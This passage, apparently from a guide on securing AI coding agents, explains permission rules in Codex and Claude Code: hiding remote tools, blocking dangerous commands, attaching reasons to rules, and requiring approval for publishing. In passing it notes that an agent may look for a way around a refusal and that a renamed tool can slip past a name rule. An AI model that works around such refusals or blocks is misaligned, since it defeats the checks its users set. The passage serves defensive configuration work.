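A name rule can remove a tool that a task doesn't need. This is especially useful for tools on remote servers, which a local sandbox doesn't control. If the agent only has to tidy the drafts, the user can hide `mail_send` and every other tool on the mail server. The agent then can't send mail except through another tool or a script, and the sandbox's network limits can block the script from sending it.

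Name rules also stop common mistakes with little effort. UT Austin's slides describe command patterns as "guardrails against accidents" and show the instructor's own settings, which allow every shell command except for about twenty well-known disasters, such as erasing the whole disk. The instructor can take this risk because copies of the important work are on another machine and the instructor reviews the agent's changes. The slides warn students not to start with the same settings.

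A rule can also record what its author intended. In Codex, an author can attach a reason to a rule, and Codex may show that reason when it asks for approval or refuses a command. OpenAI recommends that a refusal also name an alternative. An agent that learns which command to use instead has less reason to look for a way around the refusal. Even though R2 no longer blocks anything, a colleague who reads it in the settings can see that the user didn't want files deleted, and could then set up a sandbox that prevents deletion.

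Finally, rules can send a call to a reviewer when the danger depends on the call's purpose. A sandbox may let an agent publish code to a company's server because publishing is part of its job, but the sandbox can't check whether a given version is ready. In Claude Code, a rule that requires approval for one kind of command still triggers a prompt when the command runs in the sandbox. A rule that requires approval for all shell commands normally doesn't, because Anthropic treats the sandbox as a substitute for that prompt. A user who wants to review publishing therefore needs a rule specifically for it.

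Codex always asks for approval before calling an MCP tool that the tool's maker has marked as destructive. If the maker of the files server kept that mark when renaming `files_delete` to `files_remove`, Codex would ask before calling `files_remove` without any change to the user's rules. By default, the user reviews these requests, but OpenAI also lets a second agent review eligible ones.
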